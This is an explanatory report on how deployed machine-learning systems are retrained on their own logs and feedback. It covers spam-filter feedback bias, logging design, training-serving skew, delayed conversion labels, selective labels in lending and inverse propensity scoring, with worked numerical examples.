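# Limited-memory machine learning: how deployed systems are retrained on their own data and feedback

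## Limited memory and the six-step training cycle

"Limited memory" is a popular label for artificial intelligence that uses data about the past, which includes much everyday machine learning. The companies that run such systems record what the systems predicted and how people responded, then train new versions on those records. For example, an email provider's spam filter sorts incoming mail, users correct some of its mistakes, and the provider stores the corrections and trains the next version on them. This training cycle is hard to run well because the model helps to produce its own training data.

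### A spam filter in machine-learning terms

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, and those numbers are its parameters. Take a very small spam filter that uses two facts about a message: whether it contains the word "invoice" (x₁ is 1 if so, otherwise 0) and whether the sender is in the recipient's address book (x₂, in the same way). The formula adds up a score s and converts it into p, the probability that the message is spam:

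s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the parameters are b = −1, w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = −3. An invoice from a stranger then scores 1.5, so the model's prediction, p, is about 0.82. The same invoice from someone in the address book scores −1.5, and p drops to about 0.18. Real filters use far more than two facts. *The War Against Spam*, a short 2007 account of Gmail's filtering by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, estimates that even a modest email service has millions of training messages and almost as many features.

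A label is the correct answer attached to an example, here y = 1 for spam and y = 0 for wanted mail. A loss function measures the gap between prediction and label. A common choice is −ln(p) when the message was spam and −ln(1 − p) when it was not, so the loss for the stranger's invoice is 0.20 if it was spam and 1.70 if it was a genuine bill. Training means adjusting the parameters in many small steps to lower the average loss over a stored set of labelled examples. The usual method moves each parameter against the slope of the loss, which for this formula is (p − y) times the matching x, or just p − y for b. If the invoice was genuine and the step size is 0.1, w₁ falls from 2.5 to 2.42 and b from −1 to −1.08, while w₂ does not change because x₂ was 0. The prediction for the next such invoice is then 0.79 instead of 0.82.

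The trained parameters depend on the data distribution, meaning which kinds of message arrive, how often, and with which labels. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) contains every message that reached one mail server between 8 April and 6 July 2007. Of the 75,419 messages, 50,199 (about two in three) were spam. A filter trained on that mail would tend to overestimate the chance that a message is spam in an inbox where spam is rare.

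In deployment, the trained model runs on live mail that nobody has labeled yet. A threshold turns the model's probability into an action. With the threshold at 0.5, the stranger's invoice goes into the spam folder.

### Two meanings of one label

In *The four types of AI* (November 2016), Arend Hintze, an AI researcher at Michigan State University, sorted machines into four types, from least to most advanced. He wrote the article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and Robohub carries the same text as *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016). Reactive machines respond only to the present situation; his example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Limited-memory machines can look a short way into the past. The two most advanced types, which did not yet exist, were machines with a "theory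 of mind", which would represent the thoughts and feelings of others, and machines with self-awareness.

Hintze's example of limited memory is the self-driving car. It has to track another vehicle for a few seconds to work out that vehicle's speed and direction, which it uses when changing lanes. But Hintze called these observations "only transient". The car does not save them as experience to learn from, the way a human driver does over the years.

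Four years later the label had a different content. Johnson (2020), in *4 Types of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the blog of the software company BMC, kept Hintze's four names and defined limited memory as the ability to store previous data or predictions and use them to make better predictions. He also set out a cycle of six steps:

1. There is training data.
2. Engineers build a model from it.
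3. The model makes predictions.
4. People or the environment supply feedback on the predictions.
5. The feedback goes back into the data store.
6. The cycle starts again from the first step.

These two meanings conflict. Johnson's limited-memory systems learn from a stored record, but Hintze's do not, and right after describing them he asks how engineers might build systems that do. The two also classify Go-playing programs differently. Hintze discusses AlphaGo alongside Deep Blue, among the reactive machines, while Johnson counts reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with Go as one of its uses, as limited memory. Both are partly right, because Hintze was looking at the program while it plays and Johnson at how it learned to play well.

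Later explainers often give both meanings together. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* describes limited-memory AI as unable to keep a long-term library of past experiences, and in the next sentence as improving when trained on more data. Both can be true if the running system discards past data and a team retrains it on records kept elsewhere, but IBM does not make that distinction. It also classifies Netflix's recommendation engine as a reactive machine with no memory, even though the engine uses viewing history.

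From here on, this report uses "limited memory" in Johnson's sense, where developers use a system's stored data and predictions to train its later versions. The label itself matters little. The four types are a popular classification, and *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), a finance paper, adopts them "at the risk of oversimplification". Computer scientists have older schemes, such as Russell and Norvig's textbook types, which *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) lists as simple reflex agents, agents that keep track of the world, goal-based agents and utility-based agents. Hintze's car would fit the second of these well enough, and none of Russell and Norvig's types depends on whether anyone retrains the system.

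The training cycle is better supported than the label "limited memory". Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* describes Google's approach as "machine learning powered by user feedback". Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that Gmail, with more than 2.5 billion users, had added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam, and that the model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before.

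Johnson calls the six steps the "ML Active Learning Cycle", a poor name because "active learning" already refers in research to methods where the learning algorithm chooses which examples get labels. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the standard version, in which the algorithm trains on a few labelled examples, selects the cases where its predictions are least certain for a human to label, retrains, and repeats. In his toy demonstration, 30 labels picked at random gave 70% accuracy, while 30 picked by uncertainty gave 90%. The technique is for work where labels are expensive, such as marking up the individual sounds in recorded speech, which can take 400 times as long as the recording. Settles contrasts such labels with spam flags, which users provide for free.

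Active learning can also be applied to spam filtering, and one experiment shows how it differs from Johnson's cycle. TREC (2007), a series of public evaluations of text-search and filtering software, ran a task in which each filter could request a fixed number of labels and had to decide, message by message, whether to use a request. Cormack (2007), in *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*, separated this task from the modes that imitated ordinary users, some of whom report errors late or never. In Johnson's six steps, the filter makes no requests, and users choose which of the messages it shows them to label.

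### Where a system keeps its past

A deployed system can store information about the past in its parameters, in its log, or in a temporary or external memory that it reads while making a prediction.

Parameters store past data in compressed form. In the small filter above, the genuine invoice changed a weight from 2.5 to 2.42, and nobody could recover the message from that change. The log stores inputs, predictions, actions and feedback row by row, but they affect the parameters only through retraining. Until then, the filter can keep delivering a scam even if the log contains a million complaints about it.

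Temporary context includes the car's track of the vehicle ahead, or the text of a chat so far. External memory, such as a user's list of blocked senders, lasts longer. Either can change what a system does next without changing its parameters. Riemer and Peter (2025) explain in *AI doesn't really 'learn'* that the language model behind a chatbot holds only the current session. When the product seems to remember a user, the application has stored facts about that person in a separate database and inserts them into the prompt. The model stays the same until its developers retrain it, and they may use users' reactions to do so. A user who corrects a chatbot's mistake has therefore not corrected it for other users. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a typology of AI systems that act with some independence, accordingly rates memory and self-improvement on separate scales.

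Systems also differ in how often, if ever, developers use the logged data to update the parameters. Some developers freeze a model at release. Johnson calls such static models reactive machines, though he points out that building them took stored data too. A spam filter frozen in January still classifies December's mail using the patterns it had learned by January. Other developers retrain in batches. They gather new data and train a new version, which they can test before deploying it.

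Johnson's remaining option is automatic renewal, in which software updates the model as people use it. Part of Gmail's 2007 system worked this way. Taylor and colleagues describe how it kept running counts of spam and wanted mail for each sending address and domain, updated by automatic classification and by users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". The counts gave each source a reputation score, which could change very quickly, and mail from sources with very low scores went straight to spam. Such a score is a borderline case between a parameter and an external memory, but it behaves like a parameter because feedback sets its value and later predictions depend on it. Speed mattered because, the engineers wrote, the sources and content of a phishing campaign can change by the hour. But with automatic updates, a mistaken or malicious click can take effect before anyone has looked at it.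 The same system also used rules that a learning algorithm inferred from very large training sets, so one product can mix several ways of updating.

### Once round the cycle

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate one cycle for a batch-updated spam filter. The provider starts with 100,000 labelled messages (step one) and trains a model on them (step two). Over the following week, 10,000 new messages arrive. Of these, 6,000 are spam and 4,000 are wanted, though the provider doesn't know this split. The filter sends 5,900 to the spam folder and 4,100 to the inbox (step three), classifying 95% of the 10,000 correctly.

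The next step is user feedback. Suppose users report 40% of the spam that reaches their inbox, where it gets in their way, but recover only 5% of the wanted mail in the spam folder, because they rarely look there.

| Where the filter put the mail | Spam | Wanted | Errors | Errors users reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 300 | 3,800 | 300 | 120 |
| Spam folder | 5,700 | 200 | 200 | 10 |

The provider stores all 10,000 messages with their predictions and the 130 clicks (step five). It now needs labels for the 9,870 messages that drew no click. If the team treats a missing click as confirmation of the prediction, 180 spam messages enter the training data as wanted mail and 190 wanted messages enter it as spam. The team can't detect these errors from the totals, because the new data contain 6,010 messages labelled spam and the true number is 6,000. When the team retrains the model (step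 six), the new version learns 370 of the old version's mistakes as correct answers.

The clicks also distort the balance between the two kinds of error. Complaints about missed spam outnumber complaints about lost mail by twelve to one, while the actual ratio of errors is three to two. A team that relied on the complaints would make the filter stricter. If the stricter filter sent another 100 spam messages and another 160 wanted ones to the spam folder in a similar week, errors would rise from 500 to 560. Reported errors would fall from 130 to 98, an apparent improvement of about a quarter in the provider's records, because more of the mistakes would be in the spam folder, where hardly anyone looks.

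All of this follows from the fact that the filter's predictions determine which feedback it gets. The stranger's invoice scored 0.82 and went to the spam folder, so the most likely record of it is a spam verdict that nobody disputed. If it had scored 0.45, it would have gone to the inbox, and the recipient would have read it and paid it.

The percentages are made up, but Taylor and colleagues, engineers at Google, reported the same pattern from practice. They wrote that their learning systems relied heavily on user reports, that users label only the filter's errors, and that many hardly ever open the spam folder to report wanted mail. New spam campaigns particularly worried them, because if fewer than half the recipients report one, careless sampling can put most of its messages into the training data as wanted mail. They used heuristics to choose training messages and said this mitigated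 the problem. Users also have limited time to report wanted mail in the spam folder, because messages marked as spam are deleted automatically after 30 days, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*. Wen's figure for Gmail, more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware blocked, doesn't measure how much wanted mail was also blocked.

Email is a mild case of one-sided feedback, because users can open the spam folder. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) groups spam filters whose users never check that folder with search engines, which get no reaction to documents they did not retrieve, and advertising systems, which cannot observe how people would have responded to advertisements they never saw. According to the paper, one-sided feedback can cripple classical learning algorithms that adjust only after a mistake. These algorithms need someone to point out the mistake, and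 users who never open the spam folder can't report the wanted messages in it.

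## Recording predictions and turning outcomes into training data

The spam provider in the example above kept its messages, its predictions and 130 clicks, which isn't enough to train on safely. Months later, an engineer may need to know what input the model received, which version ran, what it predicted, what the system did next and what happened afterwards. Nobody can reconstruct much of this unless the system records it when it makes the prediction.

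### What goes into a log entry

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that learned, among other things, which story to put at the top of the MSN homepage. For each decision, the service logs four values, (x, a, r, p). The context x is the information the system had about the reader and the available stories, a is the action (the story it showed), r is the reward (1 for a click, 0 for none), and p is the propensity, the probability that the policy would pick that story. The service logs x, a and p immediately. The reward arrives later, often by a different route, so both messages carry the same event key, which a separate program uses to join them. The service also records the ID of the model used for each decision.

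The same design works for the spam filter. Suppose the provider delivers a random 1% of suspected spam to the inbox anyway, to find out how much of it users wanted. The entry for the stranger's invoice might then look like this:

| Field | Example | When the system writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Event key | M-20931 | At prediction |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14:07 | At prediction |
| Input | "invoice" = 1, in address book = 0 | At prediction |
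| Model version | Filter 41 | At prediction |
| Prediction | 0.82 | At prediction |
| Action | Spam folder | At prediction |
| Propensity | 0.99 | At prediction |
| Outcome | "Not Spam" click | Later |
| Time of outcome | 5 March, 18:40:22 | Later |

The prediction and the action need separate fields because the threshold that turns one into the other can change. At a threshold of 0.9, the invoice, which scored 0.82, would have gone to the inbox. A provider that delivered no messages at random would log a propensity of 1 every time, and its analysts could not use the log to estimate how a different policy would have performed. The outcome field should start empty so that "no click yet" is not confused with "no click after a month."

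Agarwal and colleagues list several ways such logs go wrong. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and typical systems then record only the editors' choice, but with the propensity for the story the algorithm picked. Recording both choices would avoid this mismatch. Other systems store a reference to a database entry instead of the input itself, and another program changes the entry before training.

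### Training-serving skew

The changed database entry is a case of training-serving skew, where the features in the training data differ from those the live model uses. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, uses the term more broadly for any difference between performance in training and in live use, including differences caused by changes in the data over time or by feedback loops. Better logging can fix the mismatch in features, but it can't prevent the data from changing over time.

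Suppose the provider gives its spam filter a third feature, the number of complaints about the sender so far. When a new scam arrives, nobody has complained yet, so the live model gets a 0. A week later 40 people have complained, and an engineer who looks up the count while assembling the training set gets 40. Most spam in that training set has many complaints, so training puts a large weight on the feature. The filter does very well in offline tests because the test data contain the same mistake. But in live mail, new scams have a count of 0, so the filter lets them through.

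Skew also arises when the training program and the live program compute the same feature differently. If only the training program converts sender domains to lower case, the model treats one sender as two. An online course by Google calls this feature skew and suggests tracking how many features it affects and in what share of examples.

Google's guide most strongly recommends saving the features at serving time and training on the saved values. The log would then hold the 0 that the live filter used. According to the guide, which gives no figures, YouTube's home page switched to this method "with significant quality improvements" and simpler code. Teams that can't log everything can log a small share of predictions as a check. On the engineering blog of the bank Nubank, Almeida describes a full version of that check, in which a team logs the features of every live prediction, writes a function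 that regenerates the training data for any pair of dates, and compares its output with the log.

A feature that an engineer adds in June has no logged values for May. The engineer can wait for the log to fill up, or rebuild the May values with a point-in-time-correct join, which looks up the value that was current at the time of each past prediction. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that live values can be stale even when the joins are correct and both pipelines share their code. If the live complaint counts run ten minutes behind, the rebuilt counts will be fresher than the ones the deployed filter uses.

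### What each kind of feedback misses

Explicit ratings are easy to collect, but users rarely give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own developers. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of language model users who give explicit ratings. With so few ratings, a small group with strong opinions or malicious intent can have a large effect on the labels.

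The design of a feedback form also affects the feedback it collects. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. In the other 32, users were almost always asked for negative feedback, but they were asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail, so the ratio of complaints to compliments partly reflects what users were asked.

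These users readily chose thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer. In scenarios with more serious problems, such as harmful output, some of them looked instead for a report button or customer support. A team that trains only on thumbs could therefore miss some of the worst failures. Users also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, some took the thumbs to be about that item and others about the whole feature, and opinions varied further when a response combined text with product listings. If the team attaches every vote to the text, some of its labels will actually be ratings of the listings.

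Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons just below the output, a label for what the user is rating where this is unclear, optional preset reasons with a text box, and a separate "Report a problem" route. They also want companies to explain how they will use the feedback, because some products sent the vote before showing the privacy notice. The advice is sensible, but the study tested whether people could use the forms, not whether the resulting data improved a model. The study also gives a reason to log which version of the form the user saw.

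Corrections carry more information than votes. A user who types "no, I meant the 2024 figures" shows that the answer failed and how. *WildReward* (2026) analyses 10,000 follow-up messages from real chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no explicit feedback and 17% were negative. Some users complained when the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, so a complaint does not prove an error. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi tried training on the content of such feedback as well as its tone. This helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

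Implicit behaviour is plentiful but ambiguous. Google warns in its guide that an item in first position gets more clicks because of its position. A user who leaves a suggested sentence unedited may like it or may not have read it, and one who abandons a session may have found the answer or given up. Long sessions can also be a bad sign. In Nam and colleagues' data, conversations with negative sentiment ran to about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive ones.

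While paid workers compared chatbot answers, Chang and colleagues recorded their mouse movements and used webcams to track their gaze. Models that had only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding the behavioural data raised accuracy to 64%. But the behaviour also depended on the page layout. Workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and the mouse followed their eyes closely only when an answer was long enough to need scrolling. A model trained on one layout may therefore do worse on another.

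Environmental outcomes are events that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or a patient is back in hospital within 30 days. One application of the Decision Service chose how many minutes to wait before rebooting an unresponsive machine, and its reward was the negative of the total downtime. Outcome data can be incomplete. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hospital may not hear about a readmission elsewhere. Outcomes can also take months or years to arrive.

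### Waiting for the outcome

Researchers have studied delayed labels mostly in online advertising, where systems predict the probability that a click leads to a conversion, such as a purchase. The delay can range from a few milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). When a purchase comes in, the system has to match it to the right click. Until then, a click that will lead to a purchase looks the same in the data as one that never will.

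The simplest solution is a fixed waiting window. The Decision Service holds each decision for a set time, which was 10 minutes at MSN, then attaches any reward that has arrived or fills in a default such as 0 if none has. The wait is the same for every decision because the system would otherwise learn from fast rewards first. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of "clickbait" articles, whose quick clicks can temporarily bias the system towards them. Rewards that arrive after the window closes are still missed.

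An advertisement might have a true purchase rate of 4%, with half of the purchases made within a day of the click. Of 10,000 clicks, 400 will lead to a purchase, but after one day the log contains only 200 purchases. If the team trains at that point and labels the other 9,800 clicks "no purchase", the model learns a rate of 2%. If a purchase is worth €50 to the advertiser, a click is worth €2, but the system bids as if it were worth €1. Testing on other one-day labels won't reveal the problem, because they show 2% as well. Waiting a month would give much better labels, but the model would then have no training data from this month's campaigns.

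Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with this by adding a second model for the delay. The main model estimates p(x), the probability that a click with features x ever leads to a purchase. The delay model assumes that waiting times follow an exponential distribution with rate λ(x), so that a share exp(−λ(x)t) of the eventual purchases is still to come after t days. Training fits the two models together, using these likelihoods:

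- for a purchase d days after the click, p(x) · λ(x) · exp(−λ(x)d)
- for a click with no purchase after t days, 1 − p(x) + p(x) · exp(−λ(x)t)

In the example, λ is ln 2, about 0.69 per day, because half of the purchases arrive within one day. With p at 4%, the probability of seeing no purchase after a day is 0.96 + 0.02 = 0.98, which matches the log. The model can therefore fit one-day data without lowering p to 2%. Compared with a confirmed negative, a click without a purchase pulls p down very little in the first minutes, about half as hard after one day, and 99% as hard after a week. After training, the system discards the delay model and predicts with p(x) alone, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena et al., 2019) explains.

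The exponential curve is a strong assumption, because people may wait until payday to buy or come back at the weekend. Ktena and colleagues describe a later model that assumes no particular shape for the delay.

A harder problem is telling a low purchase rate from slow purchases. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) writes the short-window rate as the long-window rate times the share of purchases that have arrived. If the long-window rate is 4% and half of the purchases arrive within a day, the one-day rate is 2%. A long-window rate of 2.5% with 80% arriving within a day also gives 2%, so one-day labels can't separate the two cases. The system has to estimate the delays from purchases as they come in, and changes in traffic distort that estimate. Suppose half of the purchases come on the day of the click and half on the next day. With 10,000 clicks every day, each day's 400 purchases are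 split evenly between that day's clicks and the previous day's. On a day when traffic doubles, 400 same-day purchases arrive alongside 200 from the previous day's clicks, so the same-day share rises to two-thirds. Dividing 2% by two-thirds gives an estimated rate of 3%, but the true rate is still 4%.

Li and colleagues at the video company Kuaishou correct for this by weighting past clicks according to their predicted purchases. They report that revenue rose by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1% in a live test on the company's advertising system.

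Other methods train on recent clicks and correct the result. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes systems that record every click as a negative at once and add a duplicate labelled positive if a purchase follows. In the example, 400 of the resulting 10,400 records are positive, a rate b of 3.85%, and b / (1 − b) recovers the 4% conversion rate. The method in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) gives some training examples more weight to make up for purchases that have not arrived yet. The method in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how late purchases would have changed the model's parameters, then adjusts those parameters without a full retraining.

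*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) divides the time between a click and a purchase into buckets, such as day 1, days 2 to 7 and days 8 to 30, with a separate output for each. A click with no purchase becomes a negative example for a bucket only when that bucket ends, so a three-day-old click can already train the day-1 output. Each output estimates h, the chance of a purchase in its bucket given none before, and the overall purchase rate is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃). For example, values of 2%, 1.53% and 0.52% give an overall rate of 4%. A possible risk is that the newest data could contain too many buyers, because purchases count immediately while non-purchases wait for the bucket to end. In the researchers' tests, the method did about as well as Yasui and Fujita's from 2020.

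Customers may return what they buy, so a team that cares about completed sales would have to wait for the refund period to end as well as for the purchase. The dataset in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) has 41.0 million clicks, 3.7 million conversions and 2.0 million refunds. If each refund cancels one purchase, excluding refunded purchases lowers the conversion rate from 9% to about 4%.

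### From raw signals to labels

Once the outcome is recorded, the team must decide what counts as a positive example. It often sets a threshold, such as a rating of at least four stars or a visit of at least 30 seconds. Different thresholds produce different datasets from the same log, so it is better to store the raw signal and compute the label from it. Teams using the Decision Service could test a changed reward on old data because they had stored the raw signals.

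If the signal is text, human annotators or another model have to interpret it. Nam and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sort developers' messages into five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive. They converted the categories to scores from −1 to 1 and averaged the scores over each conversation. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as negative sentiment, so the researchers used a second prompt to extract the developers' own words and scored those again. The method found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating.

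To check the labels, two of the researchers classified a sample by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's label matched their final one in 75% of cases overall (85% for negative, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive turns). The neutral figure may matter most, because the model labeled about 75% of all turns neutral. If a quarter of those contained sentiment, that would be 19% of all turns, more than twice what the method found.

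Averaging also loses information. A conversation with one message at +0.5 and one at −0.5 scores 0, the same as a conversation without any sentiment. The scores also measure satisfaction rather than correctness, and users may be satisfied with a subtly wrong or flattering answer but not with a correct one.

Errors at this stage are hard to notice because the test data usually come from the same process as the training data. They tend to show up later, in patterns like these:

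| What the team notices | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A month later, actual purchases are double the predictions | The waiting window was too short |
| Purchase rates fall in the last few days of every new dataset | Recent labels are incomplete |
| The same model scores the same case differently live and offline | Training-serving skew |
| The share of positive labels jumps while the raw signals stay the same | Someone changed a threshold, the annotators' instructions or the labelling model |

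### Rebuilding an old dataset

To trace an error in a model, the team needs the dataset that the model trained on. Outcomes that arrive late make that dataset harder to rebuild. Suppose a click on 1 March leads to a purchase on 4 March. A dataset built on 2 March labels the click "no purchase", while one built on 10 March labels it "purchase". To reproduce the 2 March model, an engineer needs the old label, even though it turned out to be wrong. If the log adds each outcome as a new row with its arrival time and never overwrites earlier rows, the engineer can rebuild either dataset by choosing the cut-off date.

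A dataset's version includes its cut-off date, the waiting window, the label rule, the feature code and any annotator instructions or labelling prompts. Li and colleagues version their definition of a conversion together with the time window and delay settings, which makes sense because a "4% conversion rate" means little without them. For tables that change slowly, Google's guide suggests hourly or daily snapshots, though it notes that these don't completely solve the problem.

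Reproducing the training of a system that learns continuously requires the order of the examples as well as the data, because the order affects the result. The Decision Service stores the order in which it processed events and any resets of the learning rate. It also derives the random numbers for each decision from the event key and an application ID, so engineers can reproduce the random choices. Early in the MSN deployment, the system produced a faulty model, and the engineers correctly identified the cause only after they could reproduce the whole run.

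## Correcting for what the model chose to show or decide

Even a complete and reproducible log is a biased sample, because it records feedback only for the actions the system took. If engineers treat it as a fair sample of all the actions the system could have taken, the next model learns the old model's selection patterns as well as the readers' preferences.

### Refused applicants have no repayment record

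Rejected loan applicants, who leave no repayment record, can far outnumber accepted ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications in the 2012 data of the American online lender LendingClub, so 86% of the cases have no outcome. The inputs are also not quite comparable, because the amount listed for a rejected application is what the person asked for, while the amount for an issued loan may already have been reduced by the credit department.

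Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because past decisions determine which cases have labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where the outcome is missing for every defendant the judge kept in jail.

The missing cases usually differ from the recorded ones. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues measured the difference using data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have turned down, and 66% of them fell at least three months behind on repayments. Among the 39,579 applicants accepted in the usual way, 39% did.

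Naive retraining can preserve the old model's choices. In a hypothetical example, a lender's early data include ten self-employed borrowers, four of whom defaulted through bad luck, although the true default rate in that group is 10%. The first model estimates their risk at 40%, so the lender rejects all self-employed applicants. A year later, the lender retrains the model on 50,000 new loans, none of them to a self-employed person. The original ten loans are still the only evidence about the group, so the second model also rejects self-employed applicants, and later models will do the same. If the first model underestimated the risk instead, the error would not last as long, because the lender would approve too many risky applicants and see them default.

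Some lenders label every rejected applicant as a default, which turns the old model's decisions into training labels. Kozodoi and colleagues tried this on Monedo's data and checked the result on the randomly approved loans. Averaged over approval rates between 20% and 40%, the applicants the new model would have approved had a bad rate of 31.4%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained without the rejected applicants.

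Tests on accepted borrowers can make a lending model look better than it is. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test put the default rate among the applicants a model approved at about 1.4%, while a test on a representative sample of applicants put it at about 21%. The lack of repayment data for refused applicants also limits fairness checks. A lender can compare approval rates between groups without any repayment data, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, but it can't directly count the creditworthy people it refused in each group.

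Outcomes are missing only where a model is more lenient than the people who made the original decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a microlender whose loan officers had made those decisions. When a model was stricter than the officers, repayment data showed which of them was right, but when it was more lenient, there was no loan to check. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) that reports a range instead of guessing the missing outcomes. Suppose a model would approve 500 of 1,000 applicants. Officers had approved 400 of these 500, and 40 of those 400 defaulted. The other 100 could all repay or all default, so the range for the model's default rate is wide, from 8% to 28%.

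### Reweighting the log

A team can do much better if the old system chose partly at random and recorded its propensities. Data are on-policy for a model if that version generated them, and off-policy if another version did. Retraining logs are mostly off-policy for the new model. Estimating a new policy's results from an old policy's log is called off-policy evaluation.

Take a site that shows each visitor item A or item B. Its current policy favours B for enthusiasts and A for everyone else, with some randomness:

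| Readers | Propensity of B | Readers who saw B | Clicks on B | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 enthusiasts | 0.8 | 400 | 80 | 100 |
| 500 others | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 25 |

The naive click rate for B is 85 clicks from 500 views, or 17%. But four in five of those views came from enthusiasts, who make up only half of the audience. Dividing each click by its propensity corrects for this, so a click from an enthusiast counts as 1.25 clicks and a click from anyone else counts as five. The corrected estimate is (100 + 25) / 1,000 = 12.5%. Showing B to everyone would give the same rate, since 20% of 500 enthusiasts and 5% of 500 others make 125 clicks.

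The general formula is inverse propensity scoring. For a new policy π and a log of n decisions,

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

where xᵢ is the context, aᵢ the logged action, rᵢ its reward, pᵢ its propensity, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) the probability that the new policy would take the same action. In the example the new policy always shows B, so π is 1 for views of B and 0 for views of A. The 500 views of A add nothing to the sum but still count in n.

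The estimate is unbiased because the propensities cancel. For a given context x, action a enters the log with probability p(a | x), and its reward then counts π(a | x) / p(a | x) times. The expected contribution is

Σₐ p(a | x) × [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] × r(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) × r(x, a)

where r(x, a) is the average reward of action a in context x. The right-hand side is exactly what the new policy would earn in that context. This holds if the propensities are correct, if the old policy gave some chance to every action the new one might take, and if people would react to an item as they did before.

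The team can also use the same log to estimate the click rate of a policy it hasn't run. Suppose the 500 views of A brought 10 clicks from 100 enthusiasts and 40 from 400 others. Showing A to everyone would give a click rate of 10%. Showing B to enthusiasts and A to the others would give (80/0.8 + 40/0.8) / 1,000 = 15%, which is better than either item alone.

If nobody recorded propensities, analysts have to estimate them, and to do that correctly they need to know what drove the choices. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a medical example from the 1980s. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. But doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who do better with either treatment. Surgery had the higher success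 rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Estimating the propensities from the counts for each stone size and reweighting reverses the totals, to about 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure. This correction is right only if stone size was the only relevant factor in the doctors' choices. If a loan officer judged applicants by their manner in the interview, analysts can't correct for it because the log doesn't record it.

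### Zero and tiny propensities

Suppose the old policy had never shown B to the others. The formula would then give 100/1,000 = 10%, as though those readers never clicked. This result would look normal, but the error can be detected from the average weight, which should be close to 1. Here it is 0.5 because the log covers only half of the new policy's choices. The click rate in the uncovered half could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the true figure lies between 10% and 60%.

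Very small propensities cause a different problem. Suppose the original example had one more reader, from a group to which the old policy showed B with probability 0.001. If this reader saw B and clicked, the click would count 1,000 times, eight times as much as the other 85 clicks combined, and the estimate would jump from 12.5% to 112%. The method is still right on average, because the old policy shows B to only one in 1,000 such readers. But a team has only one log, and the estimate will be slightly too low in most logs and far too high in a few.

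Clipping limits the damage from very large weights. Bottou and colleagues set any weight above a chosen limit to zero, and got consistent results with the limit at the fifth-largest weight in the data. Other versions reduce large weights to the limit instead. Clipping introduces some bias, but the average of the remaining weights can be used to bound it, as with the 10% to 60% range above. Bottou and colleagues report this uncertainty separately from sampling error, which is useful because a larger log reduces sampling error, but fixing poor coverage takes a different experiment.

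The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. Suppose chance had given B to 110 of the others instead of 100, and every reader who saw it clicked. The plain formula would give a click rate of 105%, and the self-normalised one 100%. The self-normalised estimate therefore tends to be steadier, but Bottou and colleagues warn against it when the log leaves some cases poorly explored. If the others never saw B, the self-normalised estimate for all readers is 100/500 = 20%, which is only the enthusiasts' click rate. The average weight of 0.5 would have revealed the problem, but dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it out.

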